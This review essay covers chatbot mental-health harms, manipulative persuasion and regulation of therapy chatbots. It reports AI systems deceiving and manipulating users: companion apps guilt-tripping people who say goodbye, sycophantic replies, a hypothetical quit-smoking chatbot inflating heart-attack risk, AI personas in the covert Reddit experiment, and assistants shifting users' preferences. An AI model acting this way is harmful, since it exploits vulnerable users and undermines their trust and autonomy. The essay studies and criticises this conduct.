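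*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of new patients at a German psychotherapy clinic between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the 812 who answered the main question, 245 (30%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Most named ChatGPT, and hardly anyone named a product built for therapy.

Of the 197 people who answered a question about crises, 121 had used a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis, and 82 of those 121 found it unhelpful. Patients still rated their overall experience at 59 out of 100. An unhelpful chatbot isn't necessarily harmful, since one that only repeats a helpline number may disappoint someone without making them worse.

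The patients' comments describe risks that a test of single replies would miss. A patient with bulimia asked for weight-loss plans. Others repeatedly asked whether a physical symptom could mean a serious illness such as cancer. Seeking reassurance this way can prolong an anxiety disorder, even if each answer is accurate and polite. One patient used a chatbot while planning a suicide attempt, "to have someone to talk to". It is unclear from the comment whether the conversation increased the danger, reduced it or had no effect.

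The survey gives a good estimate of how common chatbot use is at this clinic. It can't measure benefit or harm among users in general, because it excludes anyone who died and may miss people who recovered with a chatbot's help and never came to the clinic.

### What OpenAI's figures count

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *AI in Psychotherapy* applies the first two percentages to about 900 million weekly users and gets roughly 1.3 million and 630,000 people. The paper also gives totals for messages, but these are ten times too high for the percentages it quotes.

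These figures show how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Someone who was suicidal before opening the app is counted whether the chatbot helped, made things worse or had no effect. The figures come from automated classifiers, and nobody outside OpenAI has verified them. Because these conditions are rare, even small error rates can distort the figures substantially. If a classifier wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, it would report a rate of 0.1% even if nobody was ill, which is more than OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. Missed cases would lower the estimate.

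### Companion apps, loneliness and dependence

Studies of emotional dependence mostly compare people at a single point in time. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 36 papers on the subject, 19 of them correlational studies of this kind. In one, Danish high school students who turned to chatbots for social support were lonelier than those who didn't. The chatbots may have made them lonelier, or lonely students may have been more likely to want such support.

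Following people over time can help separate these explanations. In a study of 3,843 adolescents, those with more anxiety and depression at the start were more dependent on chatbots later, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that distress often comes first. However, the study measured them only twice, and a meta-analysis of 21 papers found that loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other.

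It is also unclear what the questionnaires measure. Researchers adapted many of them from questionnaires on smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them against clinical diagnoses. In a survey of 1,000 chatbot users, 76% showed light to moderate dependence, a share so high that the scale probably counts a good deal of ordinary use as dependence.

Interviews and forum posts show more clearly what serious attachment is like. Researchers interviewed 58 users of the companion app Soulmate after it shut down, and users compared the loss to the death of a loved one. In forum posts, Replika users described a chatbot that expressed intense needs of its own, and teenagers who used Character.AI described losing sleep and relapsing after trying to stop. These accounts show that such experiences occur, but forums can't show how common the experiences are, because people with strong feelings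 about an app are more likely to post about it.

Some companion apps discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined how popular apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these replies kept people chatting after they had said goodbye, often out of curiosity or annoyance. The replies were randomly assigned, so this is good evidence that the tactics prolong conversations, but it doesn't show that a few extra messages make anyone lonelier or more dependent.

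In the best-known experiment on loneliness, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke and whether they discussed personal matters. Diel and colleagues report that the assigned conditions had no significant effects on dependence, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up more dependent and had worse psychosocial outcomes. News coverage often emphasised the result for heavy users, which is only a correlation. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

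Newer experiments have varied how the chatbot behaves. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that talking to a sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict made people less willing to repair the relationship, even though they preferred it and were more likely to want to use it again. This is causal evidence that flattery can harm users' interests, but the study measured intentions soon after a conversation and did not track whether people lost friendships or had symptoms months later.

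*The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026) argues that therapy chatbots could also cause dependence, because they are available day and night, while a human therapist works towards the client no longer needing help. This concern about their design is plausible, but the brain research it cites on cravings comes from studies of social media and gaming, and the paper offers no comparable data on therapy chatbots.

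### Tessa, deaths and lawsuits

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. In 2023 users reported that Tessa had told them to cut calories and weigh themselves regularly, which can worsen an eating disorder, and the charity took it offline. Researchers had earlier tested a scripted version in a randomised trial, with good results, but the company that ran Tessa had since added generative features. Screenshots show that the chatbot gave the advice, but nobody has established whether it made anyone ill.

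Several families have sued chatbot companies after a death. The most prominent cases include these:

| Chatbot | Lawsuit | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | October 2024, by the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died that February | The chatbot drew him into an emotional relationship and encouraged his suicide |
| ChatGPT | August 2025, by the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California who died that April | ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help |
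| ChatGPT | November 2025, seven lawsuits filed together | GPT-4o intensified delusions and suicidal thinking, in some cases before a death |
| Gemini | March 2026, after a man's death | Gemini drove him to attempt a mass-casualty attack and to kill himself |

Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Florida case, which would end it without a ruling on what caused the death. Diel and colleagues' review, published in August 2026, describes the allegations in such lawsuits as unadjudicated.

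People can present allegations as findings when they repeat them. The BBC's headline on the Florida case and others was "Mothers say AI chatbots encouraged their sons to kill themselves". Liao and colleagues cite this article and write that the BBC "documented" a boy whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself, without mentioning that this was his mother's account. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* says more cautiously that the chatbot "was implicated" in his death.

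Some of the published chat logs are alarming whatever their effect, but a record of what a chatbot wrote can't show what the person would have done without it. A court may still find a company liable if the evidence in one case is strong enough, but that wouldn't show whether chatbots increase the number of suicides. If more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal intent in conversations with ChatGPT, some will die soon afterwards even if the chatbot has no effect, or prevents more deaths than it contributes to. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide also rarely appear in court records or the news.

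### Delusions in medical records

News reports often call delusions linked to chatbots "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Doctors have begun to describe individual cases in more detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Excerpts from his chats suggest that the chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. But the doctors attributed the episode to drugs, which can cause mania on their own. The chatbot may have strengthened his beliefs or made him harder to treat without causing the illness.

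*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports a first count of AI psychosis cases. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 patients receiving mental health care and classed 28 of them, or 0.013%, as cases. Most of the 28 were men, and their median age was 27.5. AI also featured in the psychotic symptoms of another 28 patients, whom the researchers did not class as cases.

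The true number could be higher because a case appears in the records only if someone asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer. It could also be lower, since a note that a patient's delusions grew during long conversations doesn't prove that the chatbot contributed. Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This fits the theory that GPT-4o was particularly harmful, but more people also began using chatbots over that period, and doctors became more likely to ask about them.

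OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania includes symptoms with any cause. The 0.013% figure from medical records includes only patients whose symptoms appeared to be linked to a chatbot, so the two figures are not comparable.

### Twenty-two types of harm, few of them measured

The review by Diel and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* is the broadest survey of research on how language-model chatbots harm mental health, covering 119 papers. It lists 22 types of harm, ranging from suicide and psychosis to data mining and an oversupply of chatbots, but the list comes only from the 32 papers that present arguments or opinions. Poor data security was mentioned most often, in 13 papers, followed by false information and bias, in 12 each. These figures count the papers that mention each harm, not how often users experience it.

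The empirical papers contain little more evidence of how often harm occurs. Of the 29 on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented cases or standard questions, and only two analysed patients' conversations with chatbots. A survey in the same group suggests that harmful content rarely affects regular users' mental health. Six of the seven papers on psychosis were theoretical. The strongest evidence of harm concerned the loss of practice when people let a chatbot do their thinking. In a few experiments, people who had relied on a chatbot for a mental task performed worse on later tasks.

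Diel and colleagues excluded papers on benefits and did not assess the quality of the studies they included, so the review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which papers to include, often because it was unclear how much harm a paper had to discuss.

They note that randomised trials of harm are often unethical, since researchers can't assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expect to be dangerous. But companies could add a safeguard for a random group of users and compare their wellbeing with that of other users. Chai and Meta have already run randomised tests on large numbers of users to see which models keep people talking. If such tests also asked users about their sleep, loneliness and mood some weeks later, they could provide evidence of whether chatbots cause harm and how often, which lawsuits and simulated patients cannot.

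## Consent, manipulation and divided loyalty

A person can end up healthier and still have a fair complaint about how a chatbot made that happen, so better records of harm would not settle whether it is acceptable to build chatbots that change people.

### A quit-smoking chatbot that exaggerates

Suppose a man asks a quit-smoking chatbot how likely he is to have a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking. The true figure is 10%, but the chatbot, which has instructions to do whatever gets people to quit, says 50%. He is frightened, throws away his cigarettes and never smokes again.

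On one view, the chatbot's exaggeration wrongs him even though he is better off. Akbulut and colleagues call this a process harm, because manipulation subverts a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds. They describe it as harmful *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations may outweigh it. Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* bases a similar objection on respect for autonomy and dignity.

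In an abstract on Soziopolis, the philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong because it violates people's rights against interference, and she denies that these are rights to act autonomously. This matters here because addiction already limits the smoker's autonomy. If manipulation were wrong only because it reduces autonomy, the developer could reply that the lie left the smoker more autonomous than before. That reply fails if manipulation is wrong because it interferes with a decision that was the smoker's to make.

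On the other view, harm depends on the result. Akbulut and colleagues count an outcome harm only when manipulation changes what someone believes or does in a way that is against their interests. The smoker wanted to quit and did, so he suffered no outcome harm. Sunstein's other objection, that manipulated choices may serve the manipulator instead of the person, doesn't apply to him either. If the exaggeration had frightened him but he had kept smoking, it would be just as objectionable on the process view, but his anxiety would be the only harm on the outcome view.

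But the outcome view is less favourable to exaggeration than this one success suggests, because a developer has to choose a policy for all users. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, an honest chatbot gets 100 to quit and an exaggerating one gets 110, but 50 users look up the real figure and stop believing health warnings. It is far from obvious that the ten extra quitters outweigh that loss of trust. Exaggeration may not even produce them, since in the study of 707 political issues, a model told to make up information was no more persuasive. Smoking is a different subject, but a developer who wants to justify exaggeration by its results would need evidence that it works better than the truth.

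The process view makes it hard to tell which influences are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if manipulation includes every influence except rational persuasion and coercion, and is always wrong, then no such influence is ever legitimate. It would be wrong for a walking coach to write "Go on, take the stairs today." It is more plausible that manipulation always counts against a message, but that a lie counts against it much more than a little flattery does.

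### Fighting tobacco advertising with its own methods

In *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, Wilkinson defends some manipulation for the sake of health. The example is a Californian advertisement in which the cigarettes of glamorous men wilt as a woman approaches, while a voice warns of impotence. The advertisement plays on male fears and blurs the difference between smoking being a leading cause of impotence and smoking being likely to cause it. But tobacco companies had spent years portraying smoking as manly and sexy.

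Wilkinson argues that such "counter-manipulation" can work in two ways. It may jolt smokers into thinking for themselves, which gives them more autonomy. Or it may replace the tobacco companies' influence with the health campaign's, which leaves them healthier but no freer than before. One condition of this defence is that the campaign must not use worse methods than its opponents, and lying about health effects is worse than showing a cowboy with a cigarette.

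This defence does not fit the exaggerating chatbot well. The smoker has asked it a factual question and relies on the answer, much as he would with a doctor, and Wilkinson accepts the modern view that doctors should not exaggerate to patients for their own good. A chatbot also has more room to explain than a 30-second advertisement. It can answer his questions, ask what he would like to be able to do at 60, and give the real figure, which may be frightening enough if he underestimates the danger.

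### What a therapy user agrees to

Someone who opens a therapy chatbot asks to be changed, but only in certain ways. A student who agrees to work on staying calm before exams may not have agreed to guilt trips when she skips an exercise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, so a company can't rely on her acceptance of its terms if its app pressured her into it.

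A user can't approve every sentence in advance, because even the developer doesn't know what a generative chatbot will write. Patients of human therapists can't do this either. But she could know what kinds of technique the chatbot uses and which results its developer trains it to produce. Users of Ash can't know what its training rewards, because its developer, Slingshot AI, hasn't disclosed this.

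A smoker might give a chatbot permission to scare him with false claims if necessary. He would then have less reason to complain about being deceived, but he would also have reason to doubt every figure the chatbot gave him, including the accurate ones. Agreeing to hear vivid and frightening facts doesn't create this problem.

Consent can also lapse when a chatbot's goal changes. If a company retrains its chatbot a year later to increase renewals, the student's original agreement doesn't cover that, even if the terms of service allow changes.

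A student may tell a chatbot about her father's drinking to get help with her anxiety, without agreeing that the company may use the conversation to choose advertisements. Wardle and colleagues warn that persuasion experiments also produce thousands of transcripts containing personal details about health and politics, and that journals and peers often encourage researchers to publish these transcripts. Removing names may not protect participants' identities, because the details of a story can identify the person who told it. The researchers who studied conspiracy beliefs redacted personal information before sharing their transcripts, but Wardle and colleagues say this is not standard practice.

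### Testing hidden persuasion on people who agreed to a study

The target of a covert persuader hasn't agreed to the persuader's goal. Researchers can still study hidden persuasion with some consent. Velez and colleagues told participants in advance that they might see persuasive information, but not that their assistant would argue about basic income. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants agreed to a study of conversations with chatbots that had undisclosed incentives. Afterwards, the researchers revealed each chatbot's incentive and the study's purpose. They also excluded topics such as self-harm.

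The experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) carried a more obvious risk because some chatbots argued for false beliefs. The researchers warned participants that the study might include inaccurate information, and corrected the claims before the participants left.

None of these participants gave full consent, because they didn't know what the chatbot was set up to do. But they knew they were in a study and could decline to take part. A company that hides a political instruction in its assistant doesn't warn its users or let them decline.

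### The Reddit experiment

The University of Zurich researchers who posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView did not warn their subjects. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their unpublished draft, describes randomly assigning posts to one of three kinds of reply. The first kind drew only on the post, and the second came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had changed people's minds before. For the third, another model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions to the profiling model stated that users had given informed consent, although they had not.

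The personalised replies earned a delta, the forum's mark of a changed view, 18% of the time, compared with 17% for generic replies, 9% for fine-tuned ones and 3% for human ones. The AI rates are higher than the overall figure of about eight deltas per 100 comments, partly because the draft covers only 478 of 1,061 posts, leaving out those that users later deleted. The human replies were not part of the random assignment, so the personalised replies' sixfold advantage over them is uncertain. The comparison among the AI replies is sounder. It shows no detectable benefit from profiling, which intruded on people's privacy, since the gain of one percentage point over generic replies could easily be chance.

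The accounts also posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments and found first-person claims to an identity or experience in 42.9%. All of these claims were false, though many were presumably more mundane, such as working in tech.

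The researchers argued that they had checked every comment for harm, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views. The last argument has some force, because a person who posts there does agree to be persuaded. But the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, so users, like the therapy user, had accepted a goal without accepting every method. They had agreed to hear from other people with real experiences.

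Research without consent is not always wrong. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists conditions under which an ethics committee might allow it:

| Hurst's condition | The Reddit experiment |
|---|---|
| The risk is no greater than in daily life | Probably not met, in Hurst's view, because of the trauma personas |
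| No other method can answer the question | Disputed |
| The knowledge is worth the lack of consent | The university called the insights important |
| Researchers inform people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data | Researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, and users learned from the moderators on 26 April |
| Whoever is responsible for the community gives permission | The researchers did not ask |

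Other methods existed, though none would have answered quite the same question. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, which doesn't show how people react in a live discussion. Foote and colleagues worked with moderators and invited Reddit users to talk to a chatbot, but people who know it's a chatbot may respond differently. Even if only a covert study could have answered the question, the researchers could have asked the moderators, and expecting them to refuse was a poor reason not to.

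The harm also extended beyond the people who received replies. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Getting consent from each original poster would not have solved this problem, because other members also read the comments and depend on the forum.

The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, adds that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers never sought approval for the switch to personalised replies. The principal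 investigator received a formal warning. The university at first said the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data.

### Who gains when the user stays

Someone using a therapy chatbot usually wants to recover and leave, but the operator may earn more if she stays. If an app costs $10 a month, a user who recovers and leaves after three months pays $30, while one who stays for two years pays $240. If the company also sells advertising or trains models on conversations, it gains from each additional disclosure.

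Human therapists have a similar conflict when they charge by the session, and professional rules are meant to contain it. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists must end therapy when a client clearly no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed. They must also protect confidentiality and avoid roles in which a financial interest could impair their judgement. A therapist with a waiting list also loses no income by discharging a client, because someone else takes the appointment. A chatbot can talk to any number of people at once, so its operator loses income whenever a user leaves.

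A company may have a conflict of interest without acting on it. Keeping people in the program can also be good for them, since they can't benefit from an app they abandoned after two days. A better test is whether the chatbot suggests fewer sessions when a user says she feels well, or looks for a new problem to discuss. Some companion apps already fail a similar test. De Freitas and colleagues found that these apps respond to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty.

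In the opinion article *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure*, Rajan (2026) predicts that health chatbots will keep optimising for engagement and fluency if consumer markets alone shape them. This is consistent with the incentive for companies to prolong treatment when users pay. Having an employer, school or health service pay would remove that incentive but might create other conflicts of interest. An employer, for example, may care more about a quick return to work than a full recovery, or may want to know what its staff are worried about.

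### When a chatbot changes what people want

Users' satisfaction can't settle whether a chatbot serves them, because the chatbot can change what satisfies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its developer has trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it turns out that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food and is truly content, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she asked for help.

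Carroll and colleagues represent this mathematically by letting the reward function, the rule that scores each action, depend on the person's state of mind. In their simplest case, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he would score each showing at −100. The first one turns him into a believer, and from then on he scores each at +100. Over four rounds, the total depends on whose judgement counts:

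| Judge | Score for showing conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 4 × −100 = −400 |
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 4 × 100 = 400 |

If a system scores zero for leaving a user alone, it will convert him whether it maximises his approval in each round or his approval at the end. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks resemble the first kind, and that language models trained on people's judgements of finished replies resemble the second.

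Now suppose that Bob is a smoker who doesn't want to quit, and the system can send him messages that make him stop. He resents the first message and is grateful for the rest. The scores are the same as for the convert to conspiracy theories, but many people would judge this influence more kindly. Bob's later approval can't justify it, because the convert approves just as much. The justification has to come from something the scores leave out, such as whether the messages were true, whether he had asked for help and whether the change was good for him.

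Relying only on what people wanted at the start doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If its developer trains it to satisfy his initial preferences, it will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Making a system ignore the distant future isn't enough either, because some harmful influence, such as clickbait, brings the system an immediate reward.

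Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, under which a system may influence a person only if every self that person could become would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. This would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it would also forbid the messages about smoking, because he objects to them at the start. They compare eight possible rules and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of how to do it.

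A satisfaction survey at the end of a program is weak evidence that the program treated its users well. Users' approval would be stronger evidence if they had said beforehand what change they wanted, and still approved after spending some time away from the chatbot and being told honestly how it had influenced them.

### The case for building them

All these objections have to be weighed against the harm of withholding such chatbots, which no chat log records. Many people with depression or anxiety get no treatment because there is no therapist nearby, they can't afford one or they don't want to confide in a person. A waitlist is a weak comparison for a trial, but for these people it is close to the one that matters. In the Kai trial, students with clinical anxiety were far more likely to fall below the cutoff with the chatbot than on the waitlist.

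Rajan emphasises that chatbots cost almost nothing per additional user, are available day and night and can work in many languages where clinicians are scarce. But Rajan also warns that the people with the greatest need may lack a good connection or speak a language in which the chatbot is less reliable. Rajan recommends light checks for simple wellness reminders and stricter ones for crisis support or managing chronic disease, because strict rules for everything could delay help where any sound guidance would be an improvement.

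Correcting false beliefs is another benefit. People who believe a conspiracy theory are basing decisions on something untrue, so accurate evidence improves their ability to choose. When chatbots reduced such beliefs, they mostly did so in a way that even a strict opponent of manipulation could accept. But chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so the method's success doesn't show that its operator is right. Wardle and colleagues call for an independent board to help assess which subjects researchers should try to persuade people about at all. They also point out that some participants left angry, including one who wrote "I can't argue with a computer", and that the conversation may have strengthened these participants' beliefs.

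Forbidding adults to use a therapy chatbot would need justification. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's analysis, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. A ban to protect users from a product they chose would meet that definition. It is easier to defend for children, or for people in a crisis who may be unable to judge the risks. Requiring a company to reveal what it trains its chatbot to achieve is different, because users still make the choice and have more information when they do. The exaggerating quit-smoking chatbot is also paternalistic, because the smoker agreed to get help but did not agree to let someone else decide what he should believe about his heart.

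## Rules and safeguards, and whether they work

Few laws specifically address persuasion by chatbots. Most new chatbot laws either restrict software that acts as a therapist or require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The European Union has banned some manipulative techniques, but only where they do serious harm.

### The EU's threshold of significant harm

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban covers a technique only if it meets all of these conditions:

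- It materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- It causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The quit-smoking chatbot deceives its user by exaggerating, but the Act probably doesn't forbid this, because quitting doesn't harm him. It probably doesn't forbid a shopping assistant that steers people to a sponsored ebook either. A chatbot that lied to persuade a diabetic to stop taking insulin would meet every condition for the ban. The Act is therefore closer to the outcome view of manipulation than to the process view.

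Companion apps are a harder case because a reply that makes a user feel guilty for leaving may take up only a few minutes of her time. A regulator would have to show that many such replies add up to significant harm, which researchers haven't yet done.

A second ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble exempts lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards, so a properly run therapy service shouldn't fall under the bans just because it changes how patients think.

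### Five American state laws

| State | In force since | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, label advertisements and name the sponsor |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not claim that their AI can provide professional mental health care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and they may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients |
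| New York | November 2025 | Companion chatbots need a protocol for suicidal thoughts and must remind users at least every three hours that they are not human |
| California | January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a similar protocol, must disclose that they are AI if users might be misled, and must remind known minors to take breaks |

A company can comply with Nevada's rule by changing its advertising. The Illinois law is harder to avoid, but it covers services that offer therapy. Most of the German clinic patients who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health had used ChatGPT, a general assistant. If the Illinois ban removes specialised products but leaves general assistants available, some people may switch to those.

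None of the five laws limits what a company may train its chatbot to maximise. An early version of California's bill would have restricted rewards that encourage compulsive use, but legislators removed that provision. More states are introducing measures against autonomous AI therapy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*.

General consumer protection law also bans deceptive claims about chatbots, including claims about their qualifications. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they earn money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm. The orders were part of an inquiry and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million the same year, partly because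 the app had no effective way to check users' ages.

### What a notice changes

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. The week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a notice makes people harder to persuade.

They recruited 1,500 UK adults and assigned each of them one of 60 policy issues on which the earlier study of 707 issues had found fairly strong effects. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot and rated the policy again. The chatbot, presented as outreach from a campaign, had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. It worked the same way for everyone, and only the notice on the survey page varied:

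| Notice | Participants | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label before and during the chat | 494 | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference to persuasion. In the researchers' statistical model, its effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so any reduction was probably no more than about two points. People had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it recalled it afterwards. But 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information.

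The fuller notice reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3; about 0.25 SD). People who saw it argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.49 and 0.62 points respectively on seven-point scales. They rated the chatbot five points colder on a 100-point scale but were not detectably angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

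The notice halved the measured shift, from 12.6 points to 6.3, but the true reduction in persuasion could be larger or smaller. It could be larger because no group had a neutral chat, so some of the shift may not be persuasion. If two points would have appeared anyway, for example, the notice cut the chatbot's effect from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by about 60%. It could be smaller because people who have just read that a chatbot will try to persuade them may be reluctant to admit that it succeeded.

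The notice also quoted the instruction to conceal the goal, which is probably its most off-putting part. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this quotation from that of the rest of the notice. A campaign that openly said "This chatbot will argue for the new housing law" might lose less of its influence. The notice's effect may also fade once people have seen many like it.

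A label saying that something is an AI probably matters more where people can't tell, as in the 2019 experiment on selling loan renewals by phone. Article 50 is therefore better suited to synthetic voices and fake accounts than to a chat window that everyone recognises. It would have done little for people whose assistant secretly argued about basic income, because they already knew it was an AI.

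The reminders every three hours under New York's law have a similar weakness. Someone attached to a companion app usually knows that it is a program, as ELIZA's users did. The experiment didn't test reminders or emotional attachment, so it doesn't show that the reminders are useless, but it gives little reason to expect much from them.

Utah's rule on advertisements comes closer to requiring disclosure of intent. The "Sponsored" labels in the shopping experiment gave similar information but had no clear effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor but don't govern chatbots. They add that regulators would need to be able to audit such disclosures, because a company could misstate what its chatbot is for. Disclosure could also make useful chatbots less persuasive, such as one that a health service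 uses to give parents accurate reasons to vaccinate.

### Wellness claims and treatment claims

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. This makes the maker's claims very important. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, gives an example of each of the three ways in which the agency handles mental health apps:

| How the FDA handles it | Example |
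|---|---|
| Not a device | Daily motivational tips to reduce stress |
| The FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules | A "Skill of the Day" for patients with diagnosed anxiety |
| Regulated device | Computerised therapy for a psychiatric disorder, alongside treatment supervised by a clinician |

The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products in January 2026. According to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by the maker of a wellbeing app, the guidance covers products that claim to help manage stress, but not those that claim to help treat an anxiety disorder. Two chatbots that give identical replies can therefore face very different requirements.

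This distinction is defensible, because regulators can't demand a clinical trial of every app that suggests deep breathing, and a company that promises to treat depression invites ill people to rely on it. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, told a hearing that the existing rules already deal with the main risks of wellness products. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research objected that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman's argument is the stronger one for chatbots that hold open conversations, because they have to answer whatever the user writes next, unlike a fixed page of stress tips.

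General assistants fit this scheme even less well. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* points out that people regularly use language models as mental health tools, which complicates any rule based on intended use. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview.

### No authorised therapy chatbot

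The FDA has not authorised a generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen checked the 1,614 entries on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026 and found no such product. The list is not conclusive, because the FDA warns that it isn't comprehensive, and the agency said in 2025 that it was still working out how to mark devices that contain language models. But the director of the FDA's device centre confirmed in November 2025 that there were none for mental health, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had not authorised a generative device of any kind. That broader statement depends on what counts as generative, since Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* mentions a cleared device, UpDoc, that uses a voice agent in a limited role.

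The agency has cleared some treatment programs that don't use generative AI, such as scripted ones. The latest, cleared in July 2026, is for certain symptoms of schizophrenia and is used alongside care from a clinician.

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence it should require of a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members saw a benefit in earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas. They were more comfortable with it treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. If a chatbot diagnosed and treated people with no clinician involved, trials might need to show that it did as well as one with human involvement.

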